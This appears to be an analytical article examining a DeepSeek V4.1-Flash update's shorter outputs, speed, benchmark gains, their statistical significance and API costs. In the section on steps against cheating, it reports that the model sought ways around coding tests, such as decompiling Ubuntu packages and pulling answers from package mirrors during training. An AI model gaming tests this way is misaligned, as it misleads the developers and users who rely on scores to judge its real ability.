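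A more capable model could do both under the old penalty. Suppose further training lets the model make progress sooner, so that s falls from 5,000 to 4,000. At effort 25, the preferred length drops from 11,500 tokens to 10,100 because more reasoning stops being worth the penalty earlier, and the chance of success rises from 90% to 92%. This seems the most natural explanation if the October scores hold up. Further RL, another round of merging or better teachers could each have caused the improvement, and DeepSeek may well have combined it with a stricter penalty.

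Tuning for particular harnesses could also save tokens by reducing the number of malformed tool requests an agent makes and the attempts it needs to recover from them. If so, the savings should be largest in DeepSeek Harness, CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, the products DeepSeek names, and might be smaller in other harnesses.

Finally, the October version may write shorter answers or less commentary between an agent's steps. The September penalty counts only reasoning tokens, so this would probably have required another change, such as training examples with briefer replies.

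## How much shorter are its outputs, and does that make it faster?

The October version wrote about 17% fewer tokens than the September version on the same set of tests. That figure comes from comparing two profiles by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*. Writing less probably makes the model somewhat faster at finishing tasks, though by less than 17% when the task involves much waiting for tools.

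In its English announcement and model card, DeepSeek gives no percentage or token count for how much shorter the outputs are. In the Chinese announcement, it adds that the model reaches a new best trade-off between performance and cost in several harnesses, but again gives no figure for length or time.

### What "shorter" can mean

An output can be shorter because the final answer shrinks or because the model reasons less. For an agent, it also matters whether the count covers one step or the whole job:

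- **Tokens per model call** covers everything the model writes in response to one request, which for an agent is one step of the job.
- **Tokens per finished task** adds up all the calls from the first request to the end of the job.

The length of each output and the total output for a task can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent used to take 50 calls of 1,000 tokens each to fix a bug, or 50,000 tokens in total. If an update shortens each call by 20%, to 800 tokens, but the agent now needs 70 calls because it plans less carefully, the total rises by 12%, to 56,000 tokens.

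For someone waiting on an agent, the number of tokens per finished task matters most. DeepSeek mentions task time alongside output length, which suggests that it measured whole tasks, but it doesn't say so. vLLM repeats the claim of shorter outputs but attributes it to DeepSeek, so vLLM's statement isn't separate evidence.

| Source | What it measures | Figure for the October version |
|---|---|---|
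| DeepSeek's announcements and model card | "Outputs" or "output length", undefined | None |
| Artificial Analysis, total | All output over a whole set of tests, including reasoning | 210 million tokens |

### The 17% figure

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a collection of ten tests that includes office projects, command-line work, exam questions and long documents. Artificial Analysis reports that, at max effort, the October version wrote 210 million tokens to complete version 4.3.2 of the index, 17% fewer than the 253 million the September version wrote under the same conditions.

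This is a fairly good comparison, since both versions use the same tokenizer.

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, which used index version 4.3, already gave the September total as 253 million tokens. Two of the ten tests were revised between that version and the later one, and the model's scores on both shifted slightly while its token count did not change. Artificial Analysis most likely rescored the old runs without repeating them. If the revisions also changed how much a model has to write, a small part of the 17% could come from the tests.

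The total also gives more weight to tests with many questions or very long tasks. For the September version, Artificial Analysis publishes a per-task average as well, which weights each test by its share of the index. This average is 89,000 tokens, of which 63,000 are reasoning. The other 26,000 include the final answer and the commands and files an agent writes while working.

If the October version's average fell by the same 17%, it now writes about 74,000 tokens per task, 15,000 fewer than before. If the reduction came entirely from the reasoning, that part would be about 24% shorter; if it came entirely from the rest of the output, that part would be 58% shorter. The first seems much more plausible because DeepSeek's known length penalty applies only to reasoning, but the total alone doesn't show which part shrank.

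DeepSeek has improved a model and shortened its output before. When the company retrained V4-Flash in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted about 206 million tokens, down 12% from 234 million for the preview. Those counts come from an older index with different tests, so the July model's 206 million and the October model's 210 million don't show that the two are about equally wordy.

### Shorter than before and still wordy

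The median for comparable models is 140 million tokens. The September version used 81% more than that and the October version uses 50% more, so the update closed a bit more than a third of the gap. Artificial Analysis calls the October version "very verbose", and it ranks 39th of 47 models for verbosity.

The comparison group consists of models with open weights and more than 150 billion parameters, including some that don't reason before answering and so naturally write less. But some reasoning models in the group also write much less. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, used 137 million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* gives 161 million for Kimi K3, Moonshot's much larger model, which also scored higher than the September version.

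The effort setting probably explains a good part of the wordiness. DeepSeek found that the September version's agents wrote 1.6 to 1.8 times as much after the last step up to effort 100. If the October version behaves the same way across the whole index, which is a rough assumption, lowering the effort one step from max would cut its output from 210 million tokens to between 117 and 131 million, slightly below the median. A user who finds the model long-winded at max may therefore gain more from changing the setting than from the update.

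### Tokens per second

In October, Artificial Analysis measured the update's output speed at 230 tokens per second, the sixth fastest of 79 models. It measured the September version at 194 in its launch comparison and 209 in a later one.

Most of the rise from 194 to 209 can't have come from new weights, because the weights were the same. Speed depends on the servers and how many people are using them. ifanr's *扒完DeepSeek最新论文，我发现了V4.1 Flash便宜大碗的秘密* (2026) includes user reports from the first days after the September launch, ranging from about 217 tokens per second to between 420 and 507. The October figure is well within the range for the old model.

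### Time per task

How long a task takes depends on the number of tokens, the speed at which the model writes them, and everything else that has to happen. A terse model can easily be slow:

| Model, on index version 4.3.2 | Output tokens per task | Tokens per second | Writing time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, September version | 89,000 | 209 | 312 seconds |
| Inkling | 35,000 | 160 | 169 seconds |
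| Kimi K3 | 48,000 | 34 | 1,252 seconds |

Kimi K3 writes slightly more than half as much as the September version but takes four times as long. In the launch comparison, Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI wrote only 27,000 tokens per task but took 505 seconds, compared with 414 for V4.1-Flash.

These times are less reliable than the token counts. Between the two index versions, the September version's writing time fell 25%, from 414 to 312 seconds, although its tokens per task didn't change and its measured speed rose by only 8%. Writing 89,000 tokens at 209 per second would also take 426 seconds, not 312, so the company must combine speeds and lengths in some less direct way. A change in method or server conditions can evidently shift the result by more than the 17% saving in tokens.

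The time saved by the October version can only be estimated. Writing 17% fewer tokens at the same speed takes 17% less time. If the increase from 209 to 230 tokens per second also persists, writing time falls by about 25%.

But Artificial Analysis counts only decode time here, leaving out the wait for the first token and other overhead. An agent also spends time running programs, loading web pages and waiting for tests to finish, and shorter outputs don't speed those up. Take an invented job in which the old model writes 60,000 tokens and the new one 45,000, both at 230 tokens per second, with two minutes of tool time:

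| | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 60,000 | 45,000 | −25% |
| Writing time | 261 seconds | 196 seconds | −25% |
| Tool time | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 0% |
| Total | 381 seconds | 316 seconds | −17% |

If the tools take 20 minutes to run, as they might when a large program has slow tests, the same cut in tokens would save only about 4% of the total time. A slower server could also cancel the gain. At 172 tokens per second, the new model would take as long to write its 45,000 tokens as the old one took to write 60,000.

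The speedup is larger if the model saves tokens by taking fewer steps, because it then also makes fewer tool calls. If it took a quarter fewer steps and tool time fell to 90 seconds, the whole job would be 25% faster.

丸美小沐 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash实测，花3亿token，14组任务，居然比上代贵*, tested a preview of the September version and the older V4-Flash on the same 14 sets of tasks. The preview described one picture in 7.6 seconds, while V4-Flash took 751 seconds because it couldn't see images and needed extra steps, repeatedly calling tools to extract text and analyse pixels. Across all the tasks, though, the reviewer concluded that the new model wrote faster but didn't necessarily finish sooner.

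Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models on professional work, got more favourable results for the September release. V4.1-Flash finished most agent tasks in far fewer tokens than V4-Flash-0731 and took roughly half as long on four of the company's benchmarks. It averaged 25 minutes 34 seconds per test at high effort. These results cover more models and tasks than one reviewer's trial, so they deserve more weight, but they compare V4 with V4.1 and can't be assumed to apply to the October update.

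The newest times for the October version come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*, a November comparison of DeepSeek's models on version 5.0.1 of the index. The October version took about 13 minutes per task at max effort, 10 at high and 7 with reasoning turned off. These times don't show that the update made the model slower than the September version, which took 312 seconds on different tests, with time calculated differently, and isn't in the November comparison. V4-Pro took about 17 minutes at max effort on the same tests as the October version.

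In a chat, people notice the delay before the answer begins. In November, Artificial Analysis measured that delay at roughly 44 seconds at max effort, 20 at high and just over one second without reasoning. The September version took about 10.5 seconds at max. The November figures average single requests with long agent sessions, and the earlier figure probably doesn't, so the comparison is weak evidence that the update made the wait longer. Still, the longer delay makes it hard to claim that chat users now get answers sooner.

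### Does writing less cost anything?

Between the September and October versions, the score on the same index rose from 39 to 45 while the token count fell. The overall results therefore don't support the main worry about training a model to be brief, which is that it will stop before it has checked its work. In July, Artificial Analysis had more detailed evidence for the earlier update, in which V4-Flash improved on every test in the index while writing 12% less.

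The October score is an average of ten tests, so it doesn't rule out a loss on some kind of task. It does make it less likely that the outputs are shorter mainly because the model gives up early on hard problems. The token count includes failed attempts, so giving up early would reduce the count but should also have lowered the score.

Lowering the effort setting also cuts reasoning, but it reduces the model's score. On the November index, the October version scores 33 at max, 29 at high and 19 with reasoning off. Going from max to high saves about a fifth of the time but loses four points. The extra text at max therefore still helps, and the update's saving seems to come from better use of tokens at a given setting.

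The quality of explanations is harder to judge, because most of the ten tests reward a correct result. One test, AA-Briefcase, also grades how well the model presents finished office work, but that is weak evidence of whether a student asking a maths question gets enough intermediate steps. If the October version has shortened its final answers, its explanations might get worse without lowering its score on a coding benchmark.

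User impressions are weak evidence for filling this gap. 丸美小沐 watched the September preview draw a pelican on a bicycle, detect that it looked more like a swan carrying a bowl, and rework the head and beak. This self-correction uses tokens but is worth having, and it would be a loss if the October training had removed some of it. But this was one account of an unfinished model, from a reviewer who still found faults in the final picture. Anecdotes about the October version would be similarly weak unless people ran both models on the same requests, several times each, without knowing which was which.

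## What gains does DeepSeek report on benchmarks?

DeepSeek reports higher scores for the October version on all ten tests for which it also published a September score. The gains range from 2 to 11.1 points and average about 5.

The October scores below come from DeepSeek's change log. The September scores, and those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, come from DeepSeek's technical report.

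| Test | September | October | Gain | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 31.2 | 42.3 | +11.1 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| ProgramBench (writing programs) | 20.3 | 29.1 | +8.8 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 36.8 | 42.6 | +5.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 (office workflows) | 54.8 | 60.5 | +5.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
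| Chartography, with tools (reading charts) | 78.9 | 83.0 | +4.1 | 84.0 | 79.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam (general agent work) | 31.8 | 35.4 | +3.6 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| BabyVision, with tools (basic visual skills) | 89.6 | 92.5 | +2.9 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.0 | +2.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (building a code repository) | 65.4 | 68.2 | +2.8 | 75.3 | 56.8 |
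| ZeroBench main set, with tools (hard image questions) | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Apex Bench v1.1 | not listed | 72.1 | – | not listed | not listed |

Apex Bench is a different test from MathArena Apex, the set of competition problems in DeepSeek's September results. In August, an experimental DeepSeek model scored 36.5 on a test the company called ApexBench, but DeepSeek gave no version number, so that score is a poor baseline for the new score.

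### What the tests ask

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to finish. The score, called Pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Version 4.0 is far harder than version 2.1. V4-Flash scored 82.7 on version 2.1 but only 7.0 on version 4.0. The September model, which followed V4-Flash, scored 90.6 on version 2.1. DeepSeek says the version 4.0 tasks are science-oriented and need expert knowledge of a field.

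DeepSWE tests software engineering, and the score is the share of tasks the agent resolves. In coding tests of this kind, a program usually marks the work. Suppose a calendar application shows the wrong date to users in some time zones. The agent gets the code and a description of the fault, and edits the files until it judges the work finished. The marking program then runs checks that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with checks that passed before and must still pass. An agent that repairs the dates but breaks the reminders gets no credit. DeepSeek uses both kinds of check in the coding tasks it builds for training.

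On ProgramBench, the agent writes a program and hidden tests check it. DeepSeek reports Almost@1, the share of attempts that score at least 0.95. Small improvements to many programs that scored just below 0.95 can raise this share a lot, and may account for some of the 8.8-point gain.

AutomationBench covers office work, in which an agent carries out a workflow using business software. DeepSeek used the public set of tasks.

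Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, according to *Inside AI's Need for Speed*. One published question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. "Without tools" means that the model can't search the web or run code.

BabyVision tests visual skills that young children have, such as following one line through a tangle. It requires little knowledge or language, so a model can't easily make up for weak visual perception with knowledge. In DeepSeek's runs, the model could use tools while it worked on the image.

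### Where the model gained and where it still trails

The largest gains are on two hard tests for coding agents. The October version trails Opus 5 by 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, down from 20.6, and by 7.9 points on ProgramBench, down from 16.7.

The update overtook GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench and Chartography. It didn't overtake Opus 5 on any of the ten tests, but the September version already led both models on DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, and the update extends those leads. It still trails both on Humanity's Last Exam and ZeroBench.

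*实测DeepSeek最新模型* (2026), a Chinese review of the update by 四木相对论, counts four first places among the eleven tests in DeepSeek's October table. Three are presumably on the tests just named, and the fourth is most likely on Apex Bench.

Gains in points can understate progress on the easier tests. BabyVision rose by only 2.9 points, but the September version failed just 10.4% of it, so the update removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures. The update removed about a sixth of the failures on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and about a ninth on DeepSWE, where the gain in points was also modest.

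The model's clearest remaining weakness is Humanity's Last Exam, where it scores 13.7 points below Opus 5. DeepSeek says that pre-training largely determines performance on knowledge-intensive tests. It seems likely that the October version had only more post-training. If so, it couldn't have gained many new facts, and its 5.8-point improvement on the exam probably reflects better use of knowledge the model already had.

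The score on the text-only questions rose by less, from 39.1 to 44.0, so the score on the questions with images must have risen by more than 5.8 points. Together with the gains on the three visual tests, this suggests that DeepSeek improved the model's handling of images as well as its coding, although its announcement focuses on building software.

Among open-weight models, the October version now beats Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (37.9) on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but is still slightly behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 (43.5) on Humanity's Last Exam.

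### How firm are the gains?

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of equally hard tasks would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. This version of the formula assumes one attempt per task, which either succeeds or fails.

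If Terminal-Bench 4.0 had 100 tasks, the September score of 31.2 would have a standard error of √(0.312 × 0.688 / 100), or 4.6 points, and the October score of 42.3 would have a standard error of 4.9 points. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(4.6² + 4.9²), or about 6.8 points. The gain of 11.1 points would be 1.6 times that, a little short of the common threshold of two standard errors, which chance alone exceeds only about one time in twenty.

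DeepSeek doesn't give the number of Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks alongside its scores, so the table below uses three possible values. It also includes three tests whose size is easier to establish. ZeroBench's main set has 100 questions. ProgramBench has at least 172 tasks, because DeepSeek counts that many whose reference solution passes at least 95% of the hidden tests.

| Test | Number of tasks | Gain | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
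|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 50 (assumed) | 11.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 100 (assumed) | 11.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 200 (assumed) | 11.1 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| ProgramBench | 172 or more | 8.8 | 4.6 or less | 1.9 or more |
| ZeroBench main set | 100 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 would need about 150 tasks for the gain to reach two standard errors. The smaller gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much less likely to be due to chance because the test has many questions. On ZeroBench, the update solved two more questions out of 100, which could easily be luck. By the same calculation as for Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE would need nearly 1,900 tasks for its 2.8-point gain to reach two standard errors.

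This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, when both versions attempted the same ones. The standard error therefore depends on how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the October version solved 16 that the September version had failed, but failed 5 that the September version had solved. The net gain is 11 points with a standard error of about 4.4, or 2.5 standard errors. If 25 tasks improved and 14 got worse, the net gain would be the same, but the standard error would be about 6.1 and the gain only 1.8 standard errors. DeepSeek's tables don't include the per-task results needed to tell these cases apart.

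Averaging the results of several runs also reduces some of the uncertainty, because a model at temperature 1.0 (a setting that leaves some randomness in its choice of words) may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

A score of 40% on one run of a 100-task test has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task, four runs halve the error to about 2.4 points. If it always solves the same 40 tasks and fails the other 60, every run gives the same result and the error stays at 4.9. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. When DeepSeek compared harnesses in September, it ran each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times, so its averages should contain less random noise than single runs would.

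Enough repeated runs can reliably show which version does better on these exact tasks, but predicting performance on a reader's own work requires more tasks, preferably ones that resemble that work. Repeating the runs doesn't correct a faulty test or a difference in the conditions under which the two versions ran.

### The test conditions

The scores show what the model can do at effort 100, its most expensive setting. DeepSeek set the temperature to 1.0, according to vLLM.

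DeepSeek gives more detail for the September tests. Coding agents could use up to a million tokens of context, the text a model can take into account at once, and agents working with images could use up to 512,000. Most coding tests ran in the Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness. DeepSWE ran in mini-SWE to match its official set-up, and the visual tests ran in Claude Code. AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam used their own official harnesses.

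The largest gain in the table, 11.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, reflects both new weights and a new harness. DeepSeek says the September score of 31.2 came from DeepSeek Harness, while its footnote to the October score of 42.3 names Claude Code.

The change of harness may not have helped the October version. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, the September version scored 2.6 points lower in Claude Code than in DeepSeek Harness. If the same held for version 4.0, the improvement from the new weights would be larger than 11.1 points. But the 4.0 tasks are much harder, and a harness that lowers a model's score by a few points on short tasks might raise it on long ones. Anyone with the hardware could test this by running the September weights on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code.

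Test conditions can affect scores substantially, as two older models show. DeepSeek's change log gives V4-Pro a score of 31.8 on the public AutomationBench tasks in August, but the September technical report gives the same model 43.2. V4-Flash's score rose from 25.1 to 37.7. Neither model seems to have changed, since their scores on several other tests are identical in both documents. A new version of the benchmark or a different set-up probably explains the rises, which are about twice as large as the October update's gain on that test. DeepSeek names version 1.0.6 of AutomationBench for both the September and October models, so the comparison between those two looks sound.

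DeepSeek scores ZeroBench more generously than the other tests, using Pass@5, which counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is right. A user who asks once will usually do worse. If every question were equally hard, a Pass@5 score of 51% would correspond to a success rate of about 13% on a single attempt. If the model solved the same questions on every attempt, the single-attempt rate would also be 51%. The true rate must lie between these two figures.

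### DeepSeek's steps against cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a coding test by looking up the answer. If the task is to fix a bug that the project's developers have already fixed, their fix may be on the web, in the project's version history or in a newer copy of the software left on the machine.

DeepSeek says it guarded against this in its September coding tests by restricting internet access and removing the history kept by Git, the tool most programmers use to record changes. It says it also deleted leftover files that might contain a finished solution, including downloaded packages and compiled Java and Python code. An agent can recover much of the original program from compiled code.

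The precautions were sensible, but DeepSeek acknowledges they were incomplete. DeepSeek still saw the model look for ways around the tests, for example by decompiling core packages of the Ubuntu operating system during a cybersecurity test. During training, agents had obtained answers from package mirrors, the servers that supply copies of common software. An agent that learns these tricks in training may try them again in a test.

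DeepSeek doesn't describe its safeguards for the October tests. It probably kept the same ones, but a more capable agent may also be better at finding loopholes. The scores alone can't show whether any of the 11.1-point gain on Terminal-Bench came from exploiting loopholes.

Overlap between training and benchmark tasks can also raise a model's scores, even if nobody intended it. DeepSeek builds some of its training tasks from popular public code repositories, which are a common source of benchmark tasks. The public AutomationBench tasks carry a similar risk because they could end up in training data.

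DeepSeek also tracked its model's DeepSWE score during reinforcement learning. If a developer compares many intermediate versions on a benchmark and keeps the best, that version's score will slightly overstate its ability, because some of its lead is luck. DeepSeek doesn't say it chose versions this way, but it does say it monitors the model's abilities during the last stage of training and may adjust the data in response.

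### DeepSeek chose the tests and the rivals

DeepSeek published scores on nineteen tests with the September release. In October it repeated ten of them, dropped nine and added Apex Bench. Dropping Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, a science test, is easy to explain, because the September version already scored about 90% on both and had little room to improve. But DeepSeek also dropped Terminal-Bench 3.0, on which the September version scored only 30.0, as well as Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the MathArena Apex problems and all three cybersecurity tests.

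The missing scores may have risen too, but their absence makes ten gains out of ten weaker evidence of improvement. If an update changed nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent tests would all show gains about once in a thousand times. That calculation only holds if DeepSeek chose the tests before seeing the results. A company that runs nineteen tests and publishes the best ten can easily show ten gains when the overall results are mixed. The size of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence of a real improvement than the fact that all ten scores rose.

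DeepSeek compared the October version with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although newer models were already available. A day after the release, the reviewer 四木相对论 compared it with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek's 3-point lead over Opus 5 on DeepSWE therefore doesn't mean its model beats the best competitors of October 2026.

Small leads mean little, even over the older rivals, because scores depend on the harness. In DeepSeek's own tests, the September version's DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5 to 74.2 across harnesses. DeepSeek's description of its September test settings covers only its own model, so readers can't tell from it whether the rivals had equally favourable conditions.

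The Next Web stressed that the September scores were DeepSeek's own, and there is some reason for that caution. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in August, its own scores put the model close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but outside scores were far lower, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版“V5”，但鹈鹕测试翻车了* (2026). 虎嗅 guesses that DeepSeek hadn't yet put the complete model online. If so, the outside testers didn't test the complete model, and the gap isn't evidence that DeepSeek inflated its results.

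虎嗅 also points out that V4-Flash earned its high scores with DeepSeek Harness, so those scores reflect both the model and the harness. This applies less to the October scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which DeepSeek obtained in other developers' harnesses. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam itself, so readers can check two of the three largest gains against independent results.

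In September, DeepSeek made its broadest claim about V4.1-Flash, that the model could complete "over 95% of real-world tasks". No benchmark supports this figure. None of the tests in the table samples real-world tasks in general, and the October version still fails more than half of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

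## Does the update give better results for less money?

The best independent evidence suggests that the October version gives better results for about the same money. Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 45 at an average cost of $0.26 per task, compared with 39 and $0.27 for the September version on the same version of its index. The higher score and slightly lower cost support DeepSeek's claim of a Pareto improvement.

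### Pareto improvements and Pareto curves

The term comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one measure better and none worse. Take four invented models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $0.10 |
| B | 60% | $0.20 |
| C | 58% | $0.30 |
| D | 75% | $0.80 |

B is a better choice than C because it solves more tasks for less money. A, B and D each suit some buyers, depending on how much a solved task is worth to them. On a chart of score against cost, the line through these three is called the Pareto curve, or Pareto frontier.

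An update to B that solves 66% of tasks is a Pareto improvement if it does so for $0.18, but a trade-off if it does so for $0.25, and some of B's users would then prefer the old version.

A Pareto improvement doesn't necessarily put a model on the curve. C could improve to 59% for $0.25 and still be worse than B on both measures. In English, DeepSeek says the October version is a Pareto improvement, which only compares it with its predecessor. In Chinese, DeepSeek also says the model reaches a new Pareto optimum for performance and cost in several harnesses. This stronger claim means no competing model does better on both measures. Whether it holds depends on which competitors DeepSeek counted.

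### DeepSeek's chart

DeepSeek illustrates the claim with one chart, which plots the October version's Pass@1 score on DeepSWE v1.1, the software engineering test, against its cost per task in the mini-swe-v2 harness. The caption mentions only the October version, and the accompanying text has no dollar figures. Checking the claim also requires the September version's cost per task in the same harness, which DeepSeek doesn't give in the caption or the text.

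At max effort, the score rose from 74.2 to 77.0. LLM Reference's results page, *DeepSWE 1.1*, lists mini-SWE as the harness for the September score and mini-swe-v2 for the October one. These may be two versions of the same harness, in which case a small part of the gain could come from the software around the model.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the gain of 2.8 points means about three more tasks solved. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, each model listed there attempts all the tasks four times at each effort level. The margins of error are still wide. A copy of the leaderboard from June, in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), shows 70% ± 4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at max effort and 67% ± 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting.

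Costs on the same leaderboard differ far more than scores. Claude Fable 5 averaged $21.63 per task and GPT-5.5 $7.23. Chance could easily explain a three-point difference in score, but hardly a threefold difference in cost. The Pareto claim on DeepSWE therefore depends mainly on cost. If the two DeepSeek versions are really equally good at these tasks and the new one is cheaper, the update is still a Pareto improvement.

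### Comparing curves instead of settings

One model can produce several points on such a chart, one for each effort level. It is tempting to compare the two versions at settings with the same name, but that can be misleading, as these invented figures show:

| Effort | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 66% for $0.10 | 64% for $0.08 |
| High | 72% for $0.16 | 74% for $0.14 |
| Max | 74% for $0.25 | 77% for $0.21 |

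At the high and max effort settings, the new version solves more tasks and costs less than the old one. At low, it costs less but solves fewer tasks. If its results change evenly between low and high, a setting slightly above low would solve about 67% of tasks for $0.10, more than the old version solves for the same money. On that assumption, the new version would also solve more tasks for the same money throughout this range.

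Someone who runs the model on their own machines could choose that intermediate setting. DeepSeek's API offers only three levels, so its customers would have to accept the lower score or pay for the high level.

### What the API charges

DeepSeek charges most for output, less for new input and very little for cached input. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the prices at the September launch, and DeepSeek left them unchanged in October:

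| Price per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 |

Artificial Analysis lists $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, so it uses the peak rates. Its 98% cache discount lowers the input price from $0.30 to $0.006.

Peak rates apply on weekday mornings in UTC, according to The Next Web. That is afternoon and evening in China, and night or early morning in the United States. An American company using the model during office hours therefore normally pays the off-peak rate. All three rates are halved off-peak, so the same job costs half as much. A user who can postpone work by a few hours to avoid peak rates will save much more than the update saves.

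Output still costs more than it did in July, despite a price cut in September. V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million tokens of new input in July, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek quadrupled its prices in August and then cut them in September, by as much as 32% according to analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence. Output now costs about twice the July price off-peak and more than four times the July price at peak. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its API in September, so customers can't go back to that model through the API.

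### What shorter outputs save

Consider an agent that reads 2 million tokens over the course of a job, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 60,000. An update then cuts its output by a quarter, to 45,000 tokens. At peak rates, the job costs:

| | Tokens | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,900,000 | $0.0114 | $0.0114 |
| New input | 100,000 | $0.0300 | $0.0300 |
| Output | 60,000, then 45,000 | $0.0720 | $0.0540 |
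| Total | | $0.1134 | $0.0954 |

Cutting output by 25% lowers the bill by only 16%, because output accounts for 63% of the bill and the rest doesn't change. The saving is the cut in output multiplied by output's share of the bill. The 17% cut that Artificial Analysis measured would save about 11% on this job.

Output's share varies a lot between uses. If someone asks one hard question of 1,000 tokens and the model writes 20,000 tokens in response, output makes up nearly 99% of the bill, and cutting it by a quarter saves almost the full 25%. For agents, the share depends mainly on caching:

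| The same job, with | Cost before | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of input cached, 98% discount | $0.113 | $0.095 | 16% |
| 95% of input cached, 90% discount | $0.159 | $0.141 | 11% |
| 80% of input cached, 98% discount | $0.202 | $0.184 | 9% |
| No caching | $0.672 | $0.654 | 3% |

The shorter output saves 1.8 cents in every row. If the share of cached input drops from 95% to 80%, the job costs nearly nine cents more, about five times that saving. This could happen if a harness rewrites the early part of the history at every step, so the cached text no longer matches. A developer who wants a lower bill should probably check the cache first.

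The example slightly understates the saving, because the model rereads the agent's output at later steps. If the job takes 50 steps and the harness keeps everything, the model rereads each piece of text about 25 times on average. Producing 15,000 fewer tokens therefore avoids 375,000 tokens of cached reading, which would cost about 0.2 cents, and raises the total saving from 16% to 18%.

Taking fewer steps saves more. Suppose the agent writes 45,000 tokens because it skips a quarter of its steps, and each step adds the same amount to the history. New input also falls by a quarter, to 75,000 tokens. Cached reading falls by about 44%, because there are fewer steps and each one rereads a shorter history on average. The job then costs about $0.083, or 27% less. So the same 25% cut in output can save from 16% to 27% on this job, depending on how the agent achieves it.

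### Artificial Analysis' cost per task

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of each test in its index from the number and price of the tokens the model used, including cached tokens. It divides each test's cost by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the index's weights.

| Index version 4.3.2, max effort | September version | October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 39 | 45 | +6 |
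| Cost per task | $0.27 | $0.26 | −$0.01 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 253 million | 210 million | −17% |

Artificial Analysis gave the September model 40 points on version 4.3 of its index, so comparing scores across versions would make the gain look one point smaller.

A 17% cut in output lowered the cost per task by only a cent, mainly because input accounts for most of the cost. The September version wrote an average of 89,000 tokens per task, which cost about $0.107 at peak rates, or 40% of the $0.27 cost per task. A 17% drop in that average would save about 1.8 cents, or 7%, and bring the cost per task to about $0.25.

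The published figure is $0.26, but both costs are rounded to the nearest cent, so the actual decrease could be between almost nothing and 7%. If it was well below 7%, the October version may have saved fewer tokens on the tests that count most towards the average, or its agents may have read more input. Artificial Analysis' figures for total output aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

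The cost of running the whole index probably fell by a larger percentage than the average cost per task. The September version cost $477 to run, including about $304 (64%) for output. The update wrote 43 million fewer tokens, which saves about $52, so the total fell by about 11% if input stayed the same. Output is a larger share of the total cost because tests with many questions count for more in it, whereas long agent jobs with a lot of input count for more in the average cost per task. Someone who mostly asks the model exam-style questions should therefore expect a larger percentage saving than someone who runs agents on office work.

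All these costs use peak rates. Off-peak, the October version would cost about $0.13 per task.

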